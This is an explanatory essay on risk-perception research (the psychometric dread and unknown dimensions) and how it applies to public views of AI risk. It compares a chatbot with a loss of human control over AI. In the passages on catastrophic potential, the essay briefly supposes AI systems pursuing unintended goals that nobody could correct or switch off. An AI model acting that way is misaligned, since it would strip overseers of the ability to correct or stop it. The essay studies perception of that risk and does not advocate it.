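# Dread, the unknown and public perception of AI risk

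## How psychologists began to measure perceived risk

Risk perception is people's judgement of how dangerous something is. Psychologists study it separately from the danger itself because the two often differ. Engineers, toxicologists and actuaries estimate the danger from accident records and models. The field grew out of disputes over technology in the 1960s and 1970s, and researchers have since applied its methods to subjects including bird flu, genetically modified food and artificial intelligence (AI). In this research, a hazard is anything that could cause harm and that people are asked to rate. It can be an activity such as skiing, a substance such as a pesticide or a technology such as nuclear power. Perceived risk is how risky people say the hazard is.

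The original puzzle was why many laypeople considered nuclear power one of the most dangerous technologies of the day when the industry regarded a major reactor accident as extremely unlikely. One explanation was ignorance. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) quotes an opinion analyst who blamed a "basic lack of knowledge and facts" and wanted the public educated. Another explanation was fear of radiation, which is invisible and can cause cancer and genetic damage. But medical X-rays carry similar risks, and the same public did not dread them and often underestimated their danger, so something other than radiation had to account for the difference.

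### Starr's attempt to read acceptable risk from behaviour

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineer and dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to find out how much risk society accepts in return for the benefits of a technology. He used the method of revealed preference, in which economists infer what people want from what they do rather than by asking them. Starr assumed that society, by trial and error, had already reached a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each common activity. If so, existing death rates and economic data show which trade-offs people find acceptable.

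He drew two conclusions, which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein summarise in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. The acceptable risk of an activity rises with roughly the cube of its benefits, so an activity with twice the benefits is acceptable at about eight times the risk. For the same benefits, the public accepts risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives.

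Both results depend on the assumption that people accept the risks that exist. A risk can also persist because people do not know about it, cannot avoid it or have failed to get a regulator to act. Doubts about Starr's assumptions led the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, with two colleagues, to ask people directly which risks they accept. They published the results in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* in 1978. Their approach became known as the psychometric paradigm. People rate many hazards on many scales, and researchers look for a few dimensions that underlie the ratings.

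### The 1978 questionnaire

The 76 participants were members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their families. The researchers described the group as generally liberal and environmentally minded, so its answers are not a reliable guide to what the American public thought.

Each participant judged the same 30 activities and technologies. Some were everyday products (alcoholic drinks, contraceptives, food colouring, food preservatives, home appliances, power mowers, spray cans and cigarettes) and some were sports (cycling, school and college football, hunting, mountain climbing, skiing and swimming). The forms of transport were motor vehicles, motorcycles, railways, and commercial and private aviation. The medical items were antibiotics, surgery, vaccinations and X-rays. The rest were electric power, nuclear power, pesticides, handguns, large construction projects,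 police work and fire fighting.

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in 2013 and kept the wording as close as they could to the original. Their article, *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), therefore gives a good idea of what participants had to do. Participants read that this was "a difficult, if not impossible, task", comparable to voting on laws about nuclear power, handguns or road safety.

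The study had three tasks. In the first, one group judged the risk of dying from each item and another its benefits to society. Participants in 1978 sorted index cards from lowest to highest, gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the others in proportion. A risk score of 12 meant 20% more risk than the lowest item, and a score of 200 meant twenty times as much. Those judging risk had to ignore benefits and count indirect deaths, such as those of miners digging coal for power stations.

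In the second task, all participants judged whether the present risk of each item was acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. Dividing the perceived risk by that factor gives the acceptable level of risk. In the 2013 data, for example, motor vehicles had a perceived risk of 50, and participants in the risk group wanted them to be 7.9 times safer on average, so the acceptable level was about 6.3.

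In 1978 half of all judgements were that the item should be safer, and only 40% that its risk was acceptable as it stood. This counted against Starr, because if people reject half of the risks they live with, existing death rates are a poor record of what they accept. The discrepancy varies with who is asked and when. In the broader 2013 sample, about a quarter of the answers were "should be safer". The 1978 ratings gave more support to Starr's other idea. After the researchers adjusted them to acceptable levels, participants tolerated somewhat more risk from the more beneficial items, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.42 in the two groups.

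The third task shaped the field. Participants rated all 30 items on nine risk characteristics, which are qualities of a hazard that researchers suspected of influencing how risky it seems. They used seven-point scales and rated every item on one characteristic before starting the next.

| Risk characteristic | A rating of 1 means | A rating of 7 means |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | people take on the risk voluntarily | involuntarily |
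| Immediacy | death or injury is immediate | delayed |
| Knowledge among those exposed | they know the risk precisely | they do not know it |
| Knowledge in science | science knows the risk precisely | science does not know it |
| Control | skill or diligence cannot prevent harm | skill or diligence can prevent it |
| Newness | the risk is new | old and familiar |
| Catastrophic potential | it kills people one at a time | it kills large numbers at once |
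| Dread | people can think about it calmly | people dread it at a gut level |
| Severity | a mishap is certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal |

*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared perceived risk with technical estimates of annual deaths for the 25 items that had such estimates. Experts' risk ratings followed the death estimates closely, while laypeople's followed them only moderately. Yet Slovic and colleagues report that when laypeople are asked to estimate annual deaths instead of "risk", their figures are somewhat similar to the technical ones. Ignorance of death tolls therefore cannot fully explain the difference, and laypeople seem to mean more by "risk" than experts do.

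The researchers then averaged the participants' answers for each hazard on each scale, which produced a table of 30 hazards by nine scales. Everything that follows uses this table, so it compares hazards, not people. The averages hide a fair amount of disagreement. In 1978, most of the nine scales scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

### From nine ratings to two dimensions

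Nine scales are hard to take in at once, and they overlap. Hazards that people rate as voluntary also tend to get high ratings for control and familiarity. Factor analysis, a statistical method, combines scales that rise and fall together into a few summary scores called factors.

Four scales from the 2013 study show how ratings can overlap. A correlation measures how closely two scales move together, and runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1. Across the 30 hazards, catastrophic potential and dread had a correlation of 0.68, meaning that people tended to dread the hazards they thought could kill many at once. Delayed harm and lack of knowledge among those exposed had a correlation of 0.77. The correlations between the two pairs were weak, from −0.09 to −0.34, so the four scales measure something closer to two qualities than four.

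To combine scales fairly, one first standardises them. From each rating one subtracts the average for all 30 hazards, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread around that average. Nuclear power had a dread rating of 5.28. The average was 2.84 and the standard deviation 0.92, so its standardised rating is (5.28 − 2.84) / 0.92 = 2.65, far above the average hazard. Each summary score is then a weighted sum of standardised ratings. With a weight of one half for each scale in a pair, the sums are:

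dread score = ½ × catastrophic potential + ½ × dread

unknown score = ½ × lack of knowledge + ½ × delay

The table below applies them to three hazards, using the mean ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber collected. Standardised values are in brackets.

| Hazard | Catastrophic potential | Dread | Lack of knowledge among those exposed | Delay | Dread score | Unknown score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
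| Nuclear power | 5.97 (2.46) | 5.28 (2.65) | 3.59 (0.61) | 4.39 (0.61) | 2.56 | 0.61 |
| Food colouring | 2.56 (−0.56) | 2.06 (−0.85) | 5.04 (2.07) | 5.65 (1.56) | −0.70 | 1.82 |
| Bicycles | 2.33 (−0.76) | 1.61 (−1.34) | 2.22 (−0.78) | 3.14 (−0.34) | −1.05 | −0.56 |

Each hazard's two scores give its position on a map, with dread on the horizontal axis and the unknown on the vertical axis. Nuclear power is far to the right and a little above the middle. Food colouring is at the upper left because people do not dread it, but they think that its effects would appear late and that those who eat it know little about them. Bicycles are at the lower left.

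A real factor analysis uses all nine scales and computes the weights from the correlations between them instead of setting them at one half. In the common version, the first factor is the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the differences between hazards, and the second captures as much as possible of what remains. A scale's correlation with a factor is called its loading. In the 2013 study, the loadings on the dread factor were 0.90 for dread, 0.85 for catastrophic potential and −0.88 for control. The control loading is negative only because a 7 on that scale means people can control the risk.

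Researchers name each factor after looking at which scales have high loadings on it. Fischhoff and colleagues first called their two factors "technological risk" and "severity", but these labels later changed. Dread loaded substantially on both factors, 0.67 on the first and 0.60 on the second, so the 1978 analysis did not yet contain a separate dread dimension. *Rating the Risks* added a step called rotation, which turns the axes without moving the points, so that each scale lines up as closely as possible with a single axis.

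Later studies settled on the names dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk combines dread, fatal consequences and catastrophic potential with lack of control and, in many studies, involuntary exposure or an unfair division of risks and benefits. Unknown risk combines novelty, delayed or unobservable effects and poor understanding, whether by science or by the people exposed. Several studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018, *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*), but it plays little part in the arguments about AI. Calculating the two main dimensions does not settle how well they hold up in other samples or how much of perceived risk they explain.

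### The 1987 map and its predictions

The best-known version of the map, in Slovic's 1987 *Science* article *Perception of Risk*, plotted 81 hazards. DNA technology, radioactive waste, nuclear reactor accidents and fallout from nuclear weapons were in the upper right corner, where hazards are both dreaded and unknown. Microwave ovens, water fluoridation, saccharin and oral contraceptives were at the upper left, unfamiliar but not much dreaded. Bicycles, power mowers, downhill skiing and home swimming pools were at the lower left, familiar and little dreaded. The lower right had dangers that people dread but understand well, including nuclear war, handguns and commercial aviation.

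Slovic and colleagues found that a hazard's position on the map predicts laypeople's perceived risk and attitudes to regulation quite well, and that dread risk is the more important dimension. The higher a hazard scores on dread, the more people want its risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they want. Experts' risk judgements were much less closely related to a hazard's position on the map.

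The unknown dimension may explain why some accidents affect society more than their death tolls would predict. Some analysts had proposed that the social impact of an accident with N deaths is N raised to a power α greater than 1, so that one large accident counts for more than many small ones with the same total deaths. With α = 1.5, an accident that kills 100 people has an impact of 1,000, while a hundred accidents with one death each have a total impact of 100. The formula gives an impact of zero for the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which caused no immediate deaths but greatly affected the whole industry. Slovic and colleagues suggested that people take an accident with a poorly understood technology as a warning of trouble to come, and react to that warning as well as to the deaths.

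The map depends on the questions researchers ask. In most factor-analytic studies, participants rate hazards on qualities that the researchers chose in advance. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky instead asked people how similar pairs of hazards were, and got a different arrangement. Homicide was close to war and terrorism, although its profile on the rating scales was very different from theirs. Slovic and colleagues accepted that there is "no universal cognitive map". This is relevant to any new technology, because Johnson and Tversky thought that perceived similarity to older dangers might help predict how people respond to new ones.

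The availability heuristic, another idea from the same period, is the habit of judging an event to be likely or frequent when examples of it come easily to mind. It often works, because common events are easier to recall than rare ones, but Slovic and colleagues warned that a recent disaster or a vivid film can distort the judgement.

The map predicts that people will rate AI's risk as high and want strict rules for it if they regard it as new, poorly understood, outside their control and able to kill many people at once. Those qualities would place AI in the upper right corner, near reactor accidents. The prediction doesn't depend on a disaster having already happened. Work on natural hazards, however, suggests that past disasters do matter. In a 1962 study of people living on flood plains, the geographer Robert Kates, whom *Facts vs. Fears* cites, wrote of their "inability" to "conceptualize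 floods that have never occurred". They seemed to worry only about losses up to the size of those in recent floods. No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale that some researchers fear, so by this reasoning people have nothing to recall and will prepare too little. Dread and novelty could push public concern about AI above what the evidence warrants, or the lack of a precedent could keep it below.

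## What dread and the unknown mean when the hazard is AI

AI belongs in the upper right corner of the map only if people both dread it and regard it as unknown. "Dread" and "unknown" each have several meanings in this research, and "AI" covers hazards as different as a chatbot's wrong answer and the end of human control over machines.

### Dread as a rating, a dimension and an emotion

The questionnaire that Fox-Glassman and Weber reused measured dread with a single rating. The scale contrasts gut-level dread with the calm of people who have got used to a risk. The wording is about people in general, so a participant who uses AI all day without concern can still give it a 6 for dread if everyone else seems frightened. The scale also can't separate calm that comes from habit from the calm of people who have never thought about losing control of AI, because both produce the same low rating.

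The dread risk dimension is a weighted sum of several ratings. *Judging dread*, a doctoral thesis (Griffiths, 2015), lists the qualities that Paul Slovic's team combined in 1980. A hazard scored high if people considered it dreaded, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary, unfair, hard to prevent, hard to reduce, increasing and a threat to future generations. Only the dread rating refers to a feeling, so a hazard can score high on dread risk without frightening people much. In the simplified two-scale formula from the previous section, a hazard with an average dread rating and a 6 for catastrophic potential has a dread score of about 1.2, well above the average of zero.

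Dread is also an emotion, the fear of something that has not happened yet. In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues (2024) call fear of AI "a future-oriented emotion" and distinguish it from people's reluctance to use AI after seeing it make a mistake. They asked 10,000 people how much they would fear AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Fear was associated with a mismatch between the human qualities that people thought a job requires, such as warmth or fairness, and those they thought AI could have. None of the nine scales from 1978, which were used to rate hazards such as pesticides and power mowers, covers this mismatch.

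Psychologists disagree about how much the dread dimension measures emotion. Slovic and Ellen Peters wrote that feelings of dread were the main influence on how the public perceived and accepted many hazards. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg replied that the dimension mostly measures how severe people think the consequences would be, and that its name is misleading. Griffiths tested this with 1,838 online participants from 28 countries, most of them in the United States or India. Some received a questionnaire in emotional language and others a neutral version. The emotional wording mainly affected ratings of personal control and voluntary choice, while ratings of severity stayed the same. Griffiths concluded that the dread dimension is primarily an unemotional measure of severity, and that emotion belongs to a separate factor involving control and choice.

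The result supports Sjöberg, though not as strongly as the conclusion suggests. The name of a hazard may already arouse a feeling, so a rating that stays the same when emotional wording is added could still be emotional. Even so, a high score for AI on the dread dimension would not by itself show that people are afraid, because they may simply believe that AI could kill many people and that nobody could stop it.

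### Worry, outrage and a general good or bad feeling

Worry is a feeling, whereas perceived risk is a judgement about a hazard. Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, found only a weak correlation between the two, even for the same hazard. Someone can therefore rate AI as extremely risky without worrying much about it. Sjöberg also suggested distinguishing abstract hazards from concrete ones that people can see, hear or feel. Losing control of AI would count as abstract, at least until it happened. Surveys about worry and surveys about risk can also differ in whose risk they cover. According to Griffiths, people usually judge a risk to be lower for themselves than for people in general. An accountant might expect AI to put many accountants out of work and still feel secure in their own job.

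Outrage has a more practical origin. In the mid-1980s Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant, coined the formula "Risk = Hazard + Outrage". Here "hazard" means only the technical danger, which is narrower than its usual meaning in psychometric research. Sandman listed twelve main components of outrage. Many resemble the psychometric scales: whether a risk is voluntary, familiar, dreaded, catastrophic, knowable and under one's control. Others concern the people responsible for the risk, including whether they are trustworthy, treat others fairly and respond to complaints.

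Because of those components, outrage is closer to anger at somebody than to fear of something. An illustrator may be outraged that a company trained an image generator on her drawings without permission, yet not dread AI, while her neighbour may dread an accident with a very powerful AI system and blame nobody for it. If the company apologised to the illustrator and paid her, she might be less outraged, but its systems would be as dangerous as before. Sandman, who advised companies on how to calm angry communities, holds that reducing outrage is useful to society only when the technical danger is small.

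The affect heuristic involves a weaker and more general feeling. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, define affect as a sense of "goodness" or "badness" that people may or may not notice. It comes quickly and automatically, as when one reads the word "treasure". People use the affect heuristic when they rely on this feeling instead of working out an answer. According to *Affect Risk and Decision Making*, psychologists class it as a mental shortcut because using a ready-made impression takes less effort than weighing reasons or recalling relevant examples, particularly when a decision is complicated.

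Suppose a survey participant feels slightly uneasy when she hears "AI". She has no death statistics to consult, so when asked about its risks and benefits, she relies on that unease and rates the risks high and the benefits low. If many people do this, perceived risks will be high where perceived benefits are low. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes this relationship as a consistent pattern across technologies, including nuclear energy and genetically modified food. The pattern fits the affect heuristic but does not prove that people use it, since they could also think about each technology and conclude that the dangerous ones are less useful.

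Affect can also make AI seem safer. A person who likes a chatbot may extend that feeling to AI in general, including systems very unlike the chatbot. Dread is different because it is strong, always negative and directed at a possible harm.

Researchers have used the affect heuristic to explain reactions to humanlike AI, with mixed success. According to *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), an earlier study found that people saw more risk in AI when it seemed more human, and suggested an emotional response as the reason. But other studies found that humanlike design increases trust, which usually goes with lower perceived risk. A single good or bad feeling about a system cannot easily explain why people would both trust it more and think it riskier.

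### Choice, control and the number of people harmed

Using a chatbot is mostly voluntary, although some employers expect their staff to do it. Exposure to other people's AI systems is usually involuntary. *Are the robots taking over?* (Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain, 2024) mentions COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, which was biased against black defendants. Those defendants did not choose to have software assess them. Voters also don't choose to see deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images of real people, and translators don't choose whether their clients switch to AI.

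Participants answering the 1978 questionnaire were supposed to choose a rating near the middle of the scale if some of an item's risks were voluntary and others were not. A participant who followed this rule might give AI a 4. But a hazard that everybody takes on half willingly could also get a 4, so the rating doesn't distinguish between the people who use AI and the people on whom others use it.

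The control scale measures only personal control, which is how well people's own skill or diligence protects them. Chatbot users have a fair amount of it because they can check answers, withhold private information or stop using the product. A job applicant has much less control over an employer's screening software. If humanity lost control of AI, personal skill would hardly help anyone.

Writers on AI safety usually use "control" to mean control by developers and society, whereas the scale measures personal control. Hilliard and colleagues, for example, describe the alignment problem as keeping AI systems beneficial to people as the systems become more capable, and say that it is fundamentally an issue of control. An airline passenger can have complete confidence in the pilots and still have no personal control over the aircraft. Similarly, someone who fully trusts AI developers could rate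 personal control over advanced AI at 1, which would push AI towards the dread end of the map.

Catastrophic potential, the scale for how many people a hazard kills at once, separates the possible harms of AI most clearly.

- Job loss could affect millions of people, but it would reach them employer by employer over months or years, and unemployment is not death. A participant who follows the wording should give it a low rating however serious it is.
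- A deepfake may be part of a fraud against one family, or it may mislead millions of voters on the same day. Even the second case does not fit a scale that counts deaths.
- Loss of human control, in its extreme form, would mean that AI systems pursued goals people did not intend and that nobody could correct them or switch them off. Those who fear this think it could kill everyone, so it belongs at the very end of the scale.

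People can rate a hazard's catastrophic potential as high even if it has killed few people so far. In *Rating the Risks*, participants estimated how many deaths each hazard causes in an average year and how many times higher that number would be in a disastrous year. For nuclear power, almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment of the time, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths and that the odds against such an accident in the next year were about 2,000,000 to 1. Public concern about nuclear power came largely from imagining a disastrous year. Concern about losing control of AI would have to come entirely from imagined disasters, because there is no record of ordinary years to compare them with.

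### What is unknown, and to whom

Age and familiarity don't always go together, but the newness scale of 1978 combines them, running from "new and novel" risks to "old and familiar" ones. Asteroid impacts are older than humanity, but hardly anyone is familiar with them. Chatbots are new, yet already familiar to the people who use them every day. The wording also refers to the risks of a technology, which may be much less familiar than the technology itself. A student who uses a chatbot for every essay knows the product well but may have no idea what it does to her ability to write.

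Two other scales measure how precisely the risks are known to science and to the people exposed to them. Scientists know a fair amount about some risks of chatbots, such as how often they get the answers wrong on a given test. Developers know how they trained a system, but often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. Scientists know much less about the risk of losing control of AI. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out the difficulty of calculating expected harm without accurate models of probabilities and consequences. Engineers can at least estimate the chance of a reactor accident from the failure records of pumps and valves, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems escaping human control.

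Knowing more about AI does not consistently make people more or less concerned. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) cites a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. Yet *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) cites research in which people with more knowledge of AI tended to underestimate its risks. The findings may both be right, because people who see greater risks than others do can still underestimate them. Use is also not a reliable measure of knowledge, since a person can use a product for years without learning much about it.

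Later versions of the unknown dimension also include whether harm is observable. Much of the harm from AI is hard to see. An applicant may never learn that a program rejected her, and a deepfake works best on people who do not realize it is fake. Other harms are unobserved because they have not happened yet. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* contrasts harms people have already observed, such as invasions of privacy, unfair decisions and over-reliance on AI, with harms nobody has observed, such as rogue AI. A rogue AI's destruction might be easy to see once it began.

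AI harms also vary in how delayed they are. A chatbot's advice to take the wrong dose of a drug can hurt someone within the hour, whereas over-reliance on AI may weaken a person's skills over several years. A loss of human control lies in the future, but it could happen suddenly or gradually. Participants will rate it as delayed if they think about the wait, but may rate it as immediate if they think about the event itself.

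Everyday use probably makes AI familiar one application at a time. Dong and colleagues write that warehouse robots and automated voices on customer service lines no longer make people think of a technological dystopia. People now fear AI in occupations it has not yet taken over, and most have no direct experience of AI in the six occupations in the study. Drivers become familiar with the danger of cars as well as the cars themselves, because they see accidents and hear about them from friends. Daily conversations with a chatbot, by contrast, give people no experience of losing control of AI. They might still make that possibility feel remote if people extend their good feelings about the chatbot to AI as a whole.

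Judgements about such an unfamiliar outcome may change easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University about whether AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The audience's median estimate of the probability, if developers proceed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Estimates tended to rise more among people who were less familiar with the subject (the correlation between familiarity and change was −0.38). A rise of 20 percentage points at one event suggests that many attendees had not held a settled view, though they were not typical of the public and their starting estimate was already very high.

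Science fiction complicates the idea that the worst outcomes are unfamiliar. Hilliard and colleagues argue that films such as *I, Robot* (2004), in which robots rebel against people, have shaped a shared story about AI. They also report that some laypeople treat AI and robots as the same thing. Someone who grew up with such films can easily picture machines taking over, which could make a takeover seem more likely through the availability heuristic. The films could also lead people to dismiss the danger as fantasy. Viewers may know what a robot uprising looks like in a story but nothing about alignment, which is a problem even without robots.

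The evidence for the influence of films is thin. Hilliard and colleagues write that the story has fuelled "mass hysteria", and point to the almost 34,000 people who signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatures show that many people supported a pause, but not that they were hysterical, that the wider public agreed with them or that any of them got their views from films.

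### Two AI hazards on the nine scales

The table below rates "using a chatbot" and "humans losing control of AI" on the nine scales from 1978. The ratings are the author's illustration, not data.

| Risk characteristic | A rating of 7 means | Using a chatbot | Humans losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | involuntary | 2 | 7 |
| Immediacy | delayed harm | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge among those exposed | they do not know the risk | 4 | 6 |
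| Knowledge in science | science does not know the risk | 3 | 6 |
| Control | skill or diligence can prevent harm | 5 | 1 |
| Newness | old and familiar | 3 | 2 |
| Catastrophic potential | kills large numbers at once | 2 | 6 |
| Dread | gut-level dread | 2 | 5 |
| Severity | a mishap is certain to be fatal | 2 | 6 |

The chatbot gets a 4 for delay because some of its harms are quick and others slow. Its newness rating is only one point higher than the rating for losing control of AI. Daily use makes chatbots more familiar, but their risks are still recent. Science fiction makes a machine takeover seem slightly less new than it is.

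The two-scale formulas from the previous section turn these ratings into positions on the map, with the 30 hazards of the 2013 study as the standard of comparison.

| Hazard | Dread score | Unknown score |
|---|---|---|
| Using a chatbot | −1.0 | 0.7 |
| Humans losing control of AI | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Using a chatbot is at the upper left of the map, among unfamiliar products that people do not much dread. It is about as far left as bicycles but higher up. Losing control of AI is at the upper right, almost as far right as nuclear power and a little higher than food colouring.

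Other reasonable ratings would move the points but still leave them apart. If people saw losing control of AI as a sudden event and rated it 2 for delay, its unknown score would fall to 0.9, but it would remain in the upper right. If people dreaded chatbots enough to rate them 4, their dread score would rise to 0.1, still far below 2.4.

A fairer objection is that the example compares an activity with an event. Sjöberg criticised psychometric research for concentrating on risky activities, and Griffiths illustrates the difference with nuclear energy and a nuclear reactor accident. People rating "humans losing control of AI" have to imagine that it has happened, while those rating "using a chatbot" can imagine ordinary use. This wording explains part of the gap in ratings. "Developing AI systems more capable than people" would be a closer match for using a chatbot, and would probably get lower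 ratings for dread and severity than a loss of control. It would still be involuntary for almost everybody and beyond their personal control.

### One word for many hazards

The psychologists of the 1970s asked people to rate X-rays, nuclear power and electric power separately, rather than "radiation" or "electricity generation". In *Rating the Risks*, nuclear power was at or near the bad end of every scale. Participants considered both X-rays and non-nuclear electric power more voluntary, more familiar, less catastrophic and less likely to be fatal than nuclear power, although X-rays also involve radiation and nuclear plants also produce electricity. A single rating for "radiation" would have been somewhere between the ratings for X-rays and reactors, and would not have described either accurately.

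Surveys about AI often combine very different hazards. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measures the perceived risks of AI with four statements about widespread unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, more successful manipulation of voters by political parties, and existential threats to humanity. The overall score is adequate for finding out whether general opinions of AI are related to support for its military use, but it cannot show where AI falls on the dimensions of dread and the unknown. Someone who worries only about jobs and elections can have the same score as someone who worries only about human control and survival.

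Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, raised a similar problem with opinion polls on the fear of "autonomous robots and artificial intelligence". They argued that people's sense of threat probably depends on what an AI system does and where it is used, and developed a questionnaire that they tested on three areas of application. The differences can be large even within a single profession. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* compares legal consultation with legal mediation, of which the European Union's AI Act treats only mediation as high-risk. It also cites a representative German survey of 71 AI tasks, in which the balance of perceived risks and benefits depended on the context.

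It also matters whether people imagine AI that works or AI that fails. According to *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, much research on the perceived risks of AI assumes that the tools work as intended. Better testing might reassure people about a chatbot that fails by inventing a drug dose, but it would give them no reason to worry less about a deepfake generator that produces a convincing forgery, because that tool has done what its user wanted.

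People who hear only the word "AI" have to choose their own example. Hilliard and colleagues propose that negative views tend to be about job losses, bias and conflict with human values, while positive views tend to be about particular uses, such as medicine or education. If so, asking about AI in general may bring the more threatening examples to mind.

Suppose that half of the participants in a survey think of the first illustrative hazard, using a chatbot, when they rate "AI", and the other half think of the second, humans losing control. The average scores are 0.7 for dread and 1.4 for unknown, which match nobody's opinion. Now suppose that a film or a news story raises the share who think of losing control to three quarters. The average dread score for "AI" more than doubles, to 1.6, although nobody has changed their mind about either hazard.

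## How much of perceived risk the two dimensions explain

The map can help predict reactions to AI only if the dread and unknown dimensions reappear with other participants and hazards, and also predict how risky people say a hazard is. Researchers usually express the accuracy of such a prediction as the share of variance it explains. At 0%, the prediction is no better than guessing the average every time, and at 100% it matches every rating exactly. "Explains" here does not imply a cause.

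### Repeating the 1978 study

Fox-Glassman and Weber put the 1978 questions to 75 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. The ranking of the 30 hazards by risk had changed little in 35 years, with a correlation of 0.83. Two factors again summarised the nine scales, but the balance between them had shifted.

| | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the nine scales: unknown factor | 59% | 47% |
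| Share of variance in the nine scales: dread factor | 21% | 37% |
| Loading of involuntary exposure on the dread factor | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Loading of personal control on the dread factor | −0.24 | −0.88 |

In 1978, involuntary exposure was almost unrelated to the factor later called dread. By 2013 it was a substantial part of that factor, and lack of control was one of the strongest components. This matters for AI because most people have little say over other people's AI systems. However, both samples were too small for a proper statistical comparison of the factors, and the Oregon civic activists and their families surveyed in 1978 may simply have answered differently from the mixed group of internet users surveyed in 2013.

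The nine scales explained 82% of the variance in the hazards' average perceived risk in 2013. The two factors explained 60%, so reducing the scales to two dimensions loses a good deal of information. Perceived risk rose with dread, as expected, but it fell by about the same amount as hazards became more unknown. The hazards people saw as riskiest were therefore at the lower right of the map, among dangers that people dread and understand, rather than at the upper right, where the usual reading places them.

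The list of hazards may explain this. Severity loaded at −0.70 on the unknown factor, so the unfamiliar hazards tended to be mild, such as food colouring. Nuclear power, which stood out on both factors in 1978, ranked only tenth of 30 on the unknown factor in 2013. The list had hardly any hazards that were both very unfamiliar and very deadly, so it is a poor guide to how people would rate one, such as losing control of AI.

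Another 1978 result did not reappear in 2013. The original participants wanted larger safety improvements for hazards they considered riskier, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, too weak to distinguish from chance in a list of 30 hazards. If that is right, we can infer little from a high risk rating about how much people want done. But the result needs checking before anyone relies on it, because some of the published averages are very odd. Participants who had rated risk apparently wanted skiing to be 12 times safer, but accepted handguns, which had the highest perceived risk, almost as they were.

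In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025) asked 382 online participants to rate an updated list of 24 hazards. Nine were new and reflected current concerns, such as global warming and fake news on the internet. The averaged ratings again produced an unknown factor and a dread factor, but individual participants' ratings gave only modest support for the same structure.

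### A thousand hazards

Thirty hazards are few for a factor analysis, since a handful of unusual items can determine where the axes lie. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 hazards, including artificial intelligence, and called the collection the Basel Risk Norms. In one sample, 1,506 people each rated how risky or safe 100 of the hazards were, on a scale from −100 to 100. In a separate sample, 2,360 people each rated 20 of the hazards on the nine risk characteristics. The researchers finished collecting ratings in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT launched.

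They tested predictions by cross-validation, repeatedly calculating the weights for the nine scales from nine tenths of the hazards and then predicting the perceived risk of the remaining tenth. The scales explained 81.8% of the variance in average perceived risk. This is nearly the same as the 2013 figure but a much stronger result, because a formula with nine adjustable weights can fit 30 hazards partly by luck, but cannot easily predict hazards that were not used to set the weights that way.

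The two-dimensional map did less well. Two components accounted for almost 80% of the variance in the nine scales, but nearly all of that came from the first, which resembles dread. This component alone explains about 67% of the variance in perceived risk (a correlation of 0.82, squared). The second component accounted for only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. It also didn't cleanly represent the "unknown", because newness and lack of knowledge among those exposed were related to the first component at least as strongly as to the second. With a thousand hazards, then, the map has one major dimension and several minor ones, and the choice of "unknown" as the second looks rather arbitrary.

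Hussain and colleagues also tried a method that does not depend on questions chosen by researchers. They used a large collection of word associations, in which people had written down whatever came to mind when they saw a cue word, and turned each word's associations into a list of numbers. These numbers explained 74.9% of the variance in perceived risk alone and 91.0% together with the nine scales. The scales therefore capture most of what makes a hazard seem risky on average. Part of what they miss seems to be emotional, and part has to do with how common and familiar the word is.

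### Ratings of a single hazard

Factor analysis can also compare different people's ratings of a single hazard, instead of comparing hazards. If people who rate a disease as more deadly also dread it more, the two ratings belong to the same factor. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) applied this approach to American survey data on four subjects: COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Dread, catastrophic impact and fatal consequences grouped together for all four subjects, and so did lack of knowledge among scientists and among the public. Lack of control and involuntary exposure were less consistent, forming a third factor for only two of the subjects.

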